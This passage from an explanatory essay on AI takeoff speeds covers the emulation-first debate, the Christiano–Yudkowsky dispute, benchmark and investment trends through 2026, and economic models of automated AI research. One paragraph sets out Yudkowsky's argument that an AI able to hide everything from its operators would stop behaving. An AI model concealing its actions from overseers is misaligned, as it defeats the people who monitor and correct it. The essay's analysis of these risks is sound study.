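Suppose that going straight to advanced AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding one is 70%. Suppose that an emulation stage carries a 10% risk of its own, and let x be the risk from AI afterwards. Emulations improve the overall odds only if

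(1 − 0.10) × (1 − x) > 0.70

which means that x must be below about 22%. The emulations would have to remove roughly a quarter of the original risk just to break even. If their own stage carried a 20% risk, they would have to bring the later one down to 12.5%. If it carried 30%, nothing they did afterwards could make up for it. These percentages are invented, but they show why a fairly safe emulation stage may still be a bad bargain.

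According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom gave several reasons to expect the second transition to be safer than a direct one. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them. A system is probably easier to control when its abilities are closer to your own. By then, emulations might also be cleverer than people, and the project that made them first might have a long enough lead to build AI without rushing. He concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of both transitions is unclear.

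Bostrom was less sure that emulation would make the first transition slower. *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a mailing-list post, gives one reason to expect that it would. Running more or faster copies adds brainpower, but making each copy more intelligent would take a long time, so a single agent is unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else. The post makes an exception for large groups of copies. It also measures time as the emulations experience it, and at a thousand times human speed, ten years of work would take less than four days. Bostrom also thought a slower takeoff would make shared control by several powers more likely, which he considered a drawback.

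Some readers of *The Age of Em* thought AI designed from scratch would follow emulations within hours, leaving almost no emulation era. Hanson replied with his earlier estimate that such AI would take two to four centuries to develop. Three centuries is twenty doublings of today's economy, at fifteen years each. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months if the economy doubled monthly. A typical emulation could experience a career of a century or more during each doubling, so the ten months would contain at least ten subjective centuries. Hanson doubted that studying emulated brains could even double the pace of AI research, but said that twice the pace would still leave five subjective centuries.

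Hanson's critics imagined a million of the best researchers, each running a million times faster than a person. They calculated that AI research could go a hundred billion times faster and finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson answered that such a team would cost as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. He also said that most innovation happens outside formal research, and that in some measured cases progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. But if the speedup fell to its square root, about 316,000, three centuries of work would still take only about eight hours. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't make the era long by the calendar, and Hanson also needs his argument about cost. The researchers would, however, experience more than 900 years in those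 eight hours.

His estimate of two to four centuries now looks much too long. If emulations arrived when only ten years of ordinary AI progress remained, the same method would give them about three weeks, or some 55 subjective years at a thousand times human speed. Ten subjective centuries would give careful emulations plenty of time to work on AI safety, but in that time selection, editing and isolation could also change the emulations doing the work.

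### If research yields neuromorphic AI first

Salamon was least certain whether anybody could make emulation come first. Hardware is hard to influence, and researchers were already automating scanning, so she thought funding computational neuroscience was the most likely way to speed up emulation. But progress in all three areas also helps people build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a person. Bostrom shared this worry. Builders could get such an AI working while only partly understanding it, and it would not have a human upbringing and might not have human feelings.

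The earlier arithmetic can include this possibility. Suppose that emulations, if they arrived, would cut the later risk to 10%, giving an 81% chance of getting safely through both stages, and that neuromorphic AI carries a 50% risk. Attempting emulation is then safer than the direct route only if the chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead is below about 35%. If emulations would cut the later risk only to 20%, that chance must be below about 9%.

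Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, doubted that the overlap was so large. According to Wiley's summary of their discussion, they concluded that emulation would not necessarily speed up AI very much, because people could emulate a brain without understanding its algorithms. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at the same workshop, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to be better.

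Opponents of emulation research have since made the neuromorphic objection more specific. They argue that a project will reach a complete emulation in stages. It might first model how one neuron learns over several days, then a small piece of cortex, then several pieces together. AI companies could use the results of each stage, and they have more money and staff to do so than the neuroscientists have. Keeping the results from them would require secrecy across many laboratories for many years. Complete success might be very valuable, but a project that stopped most of the way there would have produced only the dangerous results.

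If researchers can't measure how some part of a neuron changes, they can use machine learning to fill the gap, training a network until the whole system performs well. The result may act like the original brain for half a minute and then gradually diverge, because it learns by rules that no human brain uses. It is also easier to train a system to perform well than to match the original brain, so each gap filled this way makes the system more capable without necessarily making it more human.

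One reply is to fund only research that helps emulation more than AI. That would favor mapping the brain's wiring, which shows what a particular person has learned, over modeling how neurons change, which shows how brains learn and so is more useful for building an AI. This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it can't produce Salamon's emulated researchers. A copy with the right wiring but no ability to form memories could not follow a long argument or work on AI safety for 4,000 years.

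Defenders of emulation can also argue that an emulation project adds little danger if AI companies are already studying the brain's methods or don't need them. This argument has become more plausible as AI has advanced with little help from neuroscience. But that progress also weakens the case for emulation, because the benefits depend on emulation arriving before AI that far exceeds human ability, or on governments holding AI back until emulation arrives.

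Critics also doubt that a copied person would be easier to trust than an AI that developers had trained and tested at length. Lack of sleep, a drug or a small genetic difference can change a person's judgment, so a small error in an emulation might impair its judgment as much as being drunk would. People can also learn what humans value by asking living people, without destroying anyone's brain. Supporters answer that an emulation starts with human values and might keep many of them even after a careless upgrade, whereas an AI with the wrong goals might care about nothing that people care about. That is an advantage, but human values include a taste for power and sometimes for cruelty, and an upgrade could preserve those too.

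## The case for gradual takeoff from 2018, and how its predictions have fared

By 2018 most people debating takeoff had stopped expecting emulations to start it. Machine learning, in which developers train a program on data instead of writing its rules by hand, had produced a program that could beat the world's best Go players. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano on AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Alexander wrote that this made Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008, and that the "gradualist torch" had passed to Paul Christiano. Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, none of which depended on brain emulation.

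### A slow takeoff that is still fast

Christiano made his case in the essay "Takeoff speeds" and summarised it in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year.

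AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI, applied this test to estimates of past economic output. It looked for times when the economy doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only in the early millennia of farming, with none since about 3000 BC. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first such case in about 5,000 years, though he still gave it a chance of about 30%.

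Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already have much of the effect. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody would have had good reason to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform the world, because it would earn enormous profits for those six months. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

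"Slow" is a misleading name for the takeoff he expected. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can do any human work, so total output is AI output plus human output. In the table, human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
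| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output doubles again in the fifth year, so this takeoff only just counts as slow. Year 2 would look like an unusually good year for the economy, and three years later output would be doubling annually. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only a third as much as people did. By then, total output would have grown by only about a third, excluding ordinary growth, so the takeoff would count as fast.

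*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the name "slow takeoff" because Christiano's idea is about smoothness. Its author guesses that a smooth takeoff would, on average, take less calendar time than a sudden one. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to measuring takeoff by economic output, since people could lose control of events before it changes. A commenter there suggested watching share prices, which might rise as soon as investors expected profits from AI.

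### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts also tested the historical part of Christiano's argument. Its researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been rising by a metre a year and a new bridge beat it by 150 metres, that would be 150 years of progress. They called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth at least 100. They called it "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

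AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. The researchers found 88 discontinuities worth at least ten years of progress, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity. Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. These events include the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

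These numbers make jumps look more common than they are, because the researchers began with technologies already suspected of jumping. About 32% of their trends had a large, robust discontinuity. In a rougher survey of fifty technologies, drawn more widely, the figure was nearer 8%. A jump on one measure can also have little effect on the world. The telegraph cable of 1858 greatly shortened the time to send a message across the Atlantic, but it failed after about three weeks.

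So Christiano was right that smooth progress is normal, but an 8% chance of an exception, or even half that, is too high to ignore when the technology might be the most important one ever built. The counts also can't show whether AI is a typical technology, and Yudkowsky thought it was not.

### Chimpanzees, thresholds and secrets

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered "Takeoff speeds" section by section and then debated it with its author, Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). His main example was chimpanzees, which he argued have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

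Christiano had already called this a weak analogy because evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for doing science. AI developers select for usefulness, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't selecting early humans for science either, yet a few genetic changes to a brain suited to chimpanzee life produced one that could eventually build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must have very wide effects, and that AI developers might stumble on one.

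This shows that such changes exist, but not that developers would get the full benefit of a change all at once. Developers who noticed that a change made their system more general would try to sell the first crude version. Part of the human leap may also have come from culture, once people could learn from each other and build on what they learned. AI systems learn from human writing, so they have had much of that benefit from the start.

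Yudkowsky also returned to thresholds, which he had illustrated in 2008 with Fermi's reactor. He argued that the mediocre self-improving AI Christiano expected might exist for only a month, or an hour, before it crossed one, and that incentives could have thresholds too. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would behave, because it would expect its operators to catch it. If it could hide everything, it would lose that reason to behave, and its operators might see a very large offence without any small ones first.

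Christiano asked for historical examples of a secret ingredient that made one project leap ahead. Yudkowsky offered DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes much better than its predecessor. He also pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Christiano expected progress in Go to look fairly smooth after adjusting for the increase in spending when a large team took over from lone programmers. A neglected field can improve suddenly when money arrives, but he thought that AI before takeoff would be an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, leaving few easy gains for one project to find.

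Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on what would count as evidence. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that a program called EfficientZero might refute Christiano's view, because it reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. But he could not easily find out how many frames the earlier program, MuZero, would have needed. Without that number, nobody could tell whether there had been a jump or how large it was.

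Yudkowsky expected output to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulators and habit already held the economy back more than the limits of technology did. For example, scientists could design a vaccine in a day, but approval and production took the rest of the time, and perfect machine translation would not help a worker who couldn't get a visa.

This exposes a weakness in Christiano's test, which depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as how smoothly it improves. AI could improve without any sudden jumps and still fail the test if firms and governments were slow to use it. Christiano replied that deployment would get faster as AI became more capable, so there would be a period when AI took a moderate time to deploy.

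He also thought AI would take over research about as fast as people were already improving AI. Once AI had made the whole field twice as productive, the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He accepted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people kept AI out of research for years and then suddenly let it in.

### A method that could skip the middle

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the smooth progress of current systems is weak evidence about takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become generally superhuman. He expects a different method to reach that level suddenly.

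Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as a single, roughly uniform learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome, and people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have not found yet. An AI built on it would be neuromorphic.

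LLMs quickly learn to do a lot by imitating human text. Byrnes's brain-like AI would have to work most things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to take it far beyond. He thinks anything that could stop brain-like AI at human level would already have kept it from becoming useful.

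Once the method could do anything that clearly pointed towards human-level AI, Byrnes would expect it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to a rapid takeoff. He guesses that it would take zero to two years, and says a single training run might be enough. The AI wouldn't need to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's ratio of effort to resistance, the takeoff would be fast because resistance was low.

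Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system. Enough chips might already exist to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. Such a system would be the late breakthrough Sandberg feared in 2010, arriving after a large hardware overhang had built up.

One reply, based on Christiano's argument, is that developers could use extra speed, scale and copies to make up for the faults of an early version, so it would be useful well before it matched a human. Byrnes answers that takeoff would be smooth only if some obstacle let the method do impressive things but kept it below superhuman ability through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of such an obstacle.

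Commenters under *Foom & Doom 1* were less sure. One noted that several differently designed networks perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, which suggests that further gains come mostly from scale. Another hoped that new systems would "learn badly before they learn well", giving people some warning. A researcher who replied gave about a 3% chance that a small team with a few dozen top chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The same researcher gave a 10% chance that a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of AI progress, would happen before AI could do all AI research.

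The cortex shows that a more efficient method exists, but researchers may still find it piece by piece. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the cortex, through brains that were useful at every stage. Byrnes's figures for chips and person-years are guesses, as he says. His argument is also hard to check in advance, because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it takes over. His claim about LLMs is easier to test. He doubts that they will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded after a newer version of the coding assistant Claude Code had surprised his interviewer, he still described a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

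### The mathematical olympiad

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast they disagreed on, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved every problem except the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold.

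Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he had given gold only twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. Five independent results of this strength would bring the odds to 32 to one, or 97%. Christiano had written in 2022 that an AI gold might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, an update of about the same size. Both men had thought gold unlikely, and someone who had given it a 60% chance would have forecast much better than either.

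The forecast was also about when AI would reach gold, not how smoothly it would get there. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on problems that pupils must finish in two sessions of four and a half hours. A slightly worse version therefore came first, as Christiano's argument requires, but he had underestimated how quickly the better one would follow.

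### Benchmarks and time horizons

Yudkowsky asked in 2021 what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Researchers have since built several candidate measures. One is the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

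The index shows one acceleration and then steady progress. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose by about 16 points a year. Christiano expected continuous improvement that speeds up, so the record fits his view better than Yudkowsky's. But an index that averages many tests will smooth over a jump on any one of them, and a point has no fixed meaning outside the index, so the next 15 points could affect the world far more than the last 15.

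METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can take them before a model fails at it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut the recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months.

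This progress is fast and accelerating, with no obvious break, which fits Christiano's view. But AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity would be almost impossible to meet here. It requires a jump equal to ten years of progress, which at one doubling every 196 days is more than 18 doublings. A model with a one-hour horizon would have to be followed directly by one with a horizon of about 45 years. A much smaller jump could still overwhelm any institution that had planned around the trend.

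In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that METR's current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. With those tasks, METR could not reliably tell whether a later model had doubled that horizon or multiplied it by ten. So the record supports gradual progress up to tasks of about two working days but provides little evidence about longer ones.

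Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks much more like a jump. This benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported a score of 0.5% for the best model at the benchmark's release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup for comparing models.

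Percentages can exaggerate a jump, however, because a system has to become reasonably good before it scores much. If we treat the score as a rough success rate, the odds of success rose about 86-fold in the first four months and nearly fourfold in the next six weeks, which is close to threefold a month in both periods. Three scores can't establish a trend, but these are compatible with very fast, continuous progress without a sudden jump.

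Yudkowsky can fairly claim that ARC-AGI-3 resembles his picture, in which a system goes from useless to capable within months. Christiano's view also allows for this, because he expected the quickest gains on things that nobody had spent much money improving, and developers could not train for this test before it existed. The result is therefore better evidence against anyone who expected years of slow progress through the human range on every task, though Christiano did expect that on many tasks.

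### Money and firms

The two men disagreed more sharply about investment. Christiano predicted in 2021 that spending on AI research and hardware would reach trillions of dollars before takeoff. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% on 2025. Not all of that is for AI, and AI companies' revenue is far below the trillions that Christiano thought probable by the time of takeoff. But investment on this scale is much easier to explain if weaker AI is already valuable, and it is at least as useful for distinguishing the two views as the olympiad result.

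Christiano also predicted poor coding assistants, followed by slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. That has largely happened, but the benefits have been uneven. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raising programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Yudkowsky's bottlenecks and those Caplan described in his dispute with Hanson would both produce this pattern.

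Firms have adopted AI much more slowly than the models have improved. According to Census figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of firms would use it in a little under five years. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

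This is smooth growth with no sign of a jump. Yudkowsky predicted the delay more clearly than Christiano did, but the delay doesn't support the rest of his forecast, since someone who thought AI was an ordinary technology would also expect slow adoption. Christiano answered that more capable AI would be quicker to deploy. There is some hint of this in the figures for large companies, but not yet in their profits.

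World output has not started doubling every four years, so Christiano's test has not yet settled which view is right. Rapid progress in the models makes it harder for his prediction to pass, because it leaves less time for weaker AI to spread. A four-year doubling that started in October 2026 would end in October 2030. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy within a single year before then should expect a fast takeoff by his definition, even if every benchmark rises smoothly beforehand.

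## Whether automated AI research would feed on itself, as estimated from 2023 to 2026

Christiano expected each doubling of the AI field's productivity to come sooner than the one before, once AI began doing the research. That happens only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to quantify this in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). Economists and AI researchers have since revised his estimates or replaced his method.

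### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by what people earned for doing them in 2020, so a task that earned 2% of all pay counts as 2% of tasks. "Readily" means that firms could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The definition measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Davidson thought AI's effect on the world probably mattered more but was harder to forecast, because it also depends on regulation and other delays.

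The model ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks need than the first 20% of tasks. Davidson guessed between ten and a billion times as much, most likely around 10,000. The evidence was thin, as a summary on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, shows. Some people can do far more jobs than others even though human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 used about a hundred times the effective compute of GPT-3, and the improvement seemed smaller than going from a fifth of all jobs to all of them.

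In the model, early successes attract investment, and AI then takes over more and more of the research on software and chips. To show how fast this research could go, Davidson supposed that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. If the work has become a hundred times harder by the time AI reaches human level, the next doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. But a company that had spent four months training a human-level AI could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the machines it used for training. Dividing the work among those copies gives two weeks for the next doubling, and Davidson allowed about a month.

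Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years and ends with human-level AI in 2043. He expected AI far beyond human ability 1 to 12 months after that. Bostrom's takeoff starts where Davidson's ends, so the 1 to 12 months is the figure to compare with Bostrom's classes.

The model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty minor ones, many of them guesses. Alexander tried changing them and found that the predicted date of human-level AI shifted easily, while the sharp acceleration was hard to remove. It disappeared if he assumed that extra researchers hardly help, or that the tasks AI can't do delay everything else. It also disappeared under the model's "conservative" settings, for reasons he couldn't trace to any of the main inputs.

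The investment forecast became outdated the fastest. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034. Alexander already thought in 2023 that this was much too late, and the capital spending planned for 2026 has since confirmed it. Earlier spending brings human-level AI sooner, but it may also slow the last stretch, because companies that are already spending heavily have less room to increase their budgets then.

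### Better software on the same machines

A chip factory takes years to build, but a company can deploy better software almost at once. Later models therefore treat hardware as fixed, and the question is whether software improvements alone could keep research accelerating. These models resemble Shulman's 2008 model, with AI systems in place of emulated engineers. Progress again speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Most of the models start at the point where AI does all the research.

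In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, provided that an expert-level model costs no more to run than today's models. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They base the estimate on OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and on a set of AI research tasks in which models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even the low end far exceeds the thousands of researchers AI companies now employ.

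Economists estimate r from fields that have records of both software efficiency and the number of people working on it. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the results. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) used computer vision and language models, among others. Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) compared several fields and gave only a range, from 1 to 4.

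| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values for r are above 1, but only the range for language models contains no values below 1. The measurements are crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger machines. The transformer, for instance, improves large models much more than small ones. If bigger machines did contribute, r would be lower with hardware fixed than the historical record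 suggests. However, including the improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which most estimates leave out, would raise r.

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4. Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If AI took over all the research now, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The formula reaches infinity after about 19 months, so something would have to slow progress before then.

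This calculation is conservative in leaving out any immediate jump in pace from replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers. But it assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, even though people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

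The next table applies the method to other values of r. It assumes, roughly as Chan and colleagues do, that a fixed number of researchers' rate of progress would halve each time software became twice as efficient.

| r | Improvement in software needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | The pace keeps falling | Never |
| 1.1 | 10 billion times | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 100,000 times | 2.6 years |
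| 1.4 | About 300 times | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 13 times | 9 months |

In theory, an r just above 1 is enough for acceleration, but software might reach its limits long before it became 10 billion times more efficient. Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for this in their Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They gave such a burst about a 60% chance of packing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of packing in more than ten. To estimate how far software could improve, they asked various people how much more efficient than a brain it might become. One of the two researchers later agreed with a critic that their simulation greatly understated the uncertainty about this limit, and that very dramatic explosions deserved more weight. A wider range of possible limits should also make it more likely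 that the burst would end early.

### Whether experiments would run short

A company with 20 million automated researchers would have no more chips than before to test their ideas on. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use σ% more computing per worker. At σ = 0, they need computing and workers in a fixed ratio, so adding researchers without adding chips produces no more research, just as hiring another baker produces no more bread when a bakery's only oven is full.

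Suppose research depends equally on labour and computing, and a company gets a hundred times as many researchers without any new chips. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0, research output doesn't change. At two-thirds, the value in Davidson's 2023 model, output rises 3.3-fold, and unlimited labour could not raise it more than fourfold. At 2.6, output rises about 35-fold, and a million times as many researchers would raise it about 320,000-fold. Whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to how far extra labour can raise output, so a software explosion would require discoveries to get easier as software improved. If they did, a fixed staff of humans would eventually cause a software explosion too.

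Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how much labour and computing AI companies had bought. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024, only 27 company-years in total. They took staff numbers from a business database, and wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job advertisements and salary websites. They used the rental cost of chips as the price of computing. They had almost no direct information about how much computing each company used for research, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company in every year.

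The first of two analyses treats raw computing power as the input to research. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This gives σ = 2.58, which means computing and labour are good substitutes and a software explosion is possible.

The second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest model. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. In the data, the price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if people couldn't replace experiments. The estimate is σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a fixed stock of chips would stop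 the explosion.

Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. The first version has better data, but adding the size of the largest model to the analysis reversed its result. That addition should have made little difference if raw computing were the right measure. The second version relies much more heavily on the assumption about research spending. If every company always spends a third as much on research as on training, the number of full-size experiments it can afford never changes, so the data contain no real variation in one of the two inputs.

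The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small tests. If a test a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. This large gain would happen only once, and progress would then reach a new, higher limit unless tests kept getting smaller relative to the largest models. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think AI might improve such predictions further. They call the evidence on computing mixed and say more data are needed.

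### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth it requires. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who was looking.

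The models of r already include this difficulty. They ask whether the number of researchers would grow quickly enough to overcome it, and Moore's law is a good example of how it might. Computer chips doubled in capacity about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied more researchers, chip research would have accelerated despite its falling productivity. (The effort includes spending on equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.)

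Thorstad acknowledges that many models include diminishing returns. His stronger argument is that even a slight loss per cycle adds up over many cycles, and that rapid growth often stops. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity in 2026. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, so the disagreement is about how far AI would get first. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI would become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. Even if he is right, AI could still compress years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues count that as an explosion, and at r = 1.4 it takes about eight doublings of software efficiency.

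Thorstad applies the same objection to emulation. He accepts that the easy gains Bostrom expected after the first emulation are plausible, but sees no reason to think they would last long enough to produce a superintelligence. The estimates of r for AI software can't provide one, since nobody has any record of improving emulations.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so if a program gains 50 points every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about a third every year, which is exponential growth. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it is also a problem for anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence, because that prediction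 means little until they choose a scale.

### How long each round takes

Ord has a different objection to the standard formulas. They treat research as continuous, so every slight improvement in AI immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a model before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

To see the difference, let A be an AI system's ability, and suppose each round adds A² to it. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five rounds. At six months a round, that takes two and a half years. The continuous version of the same rule is

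dA/dt = A²

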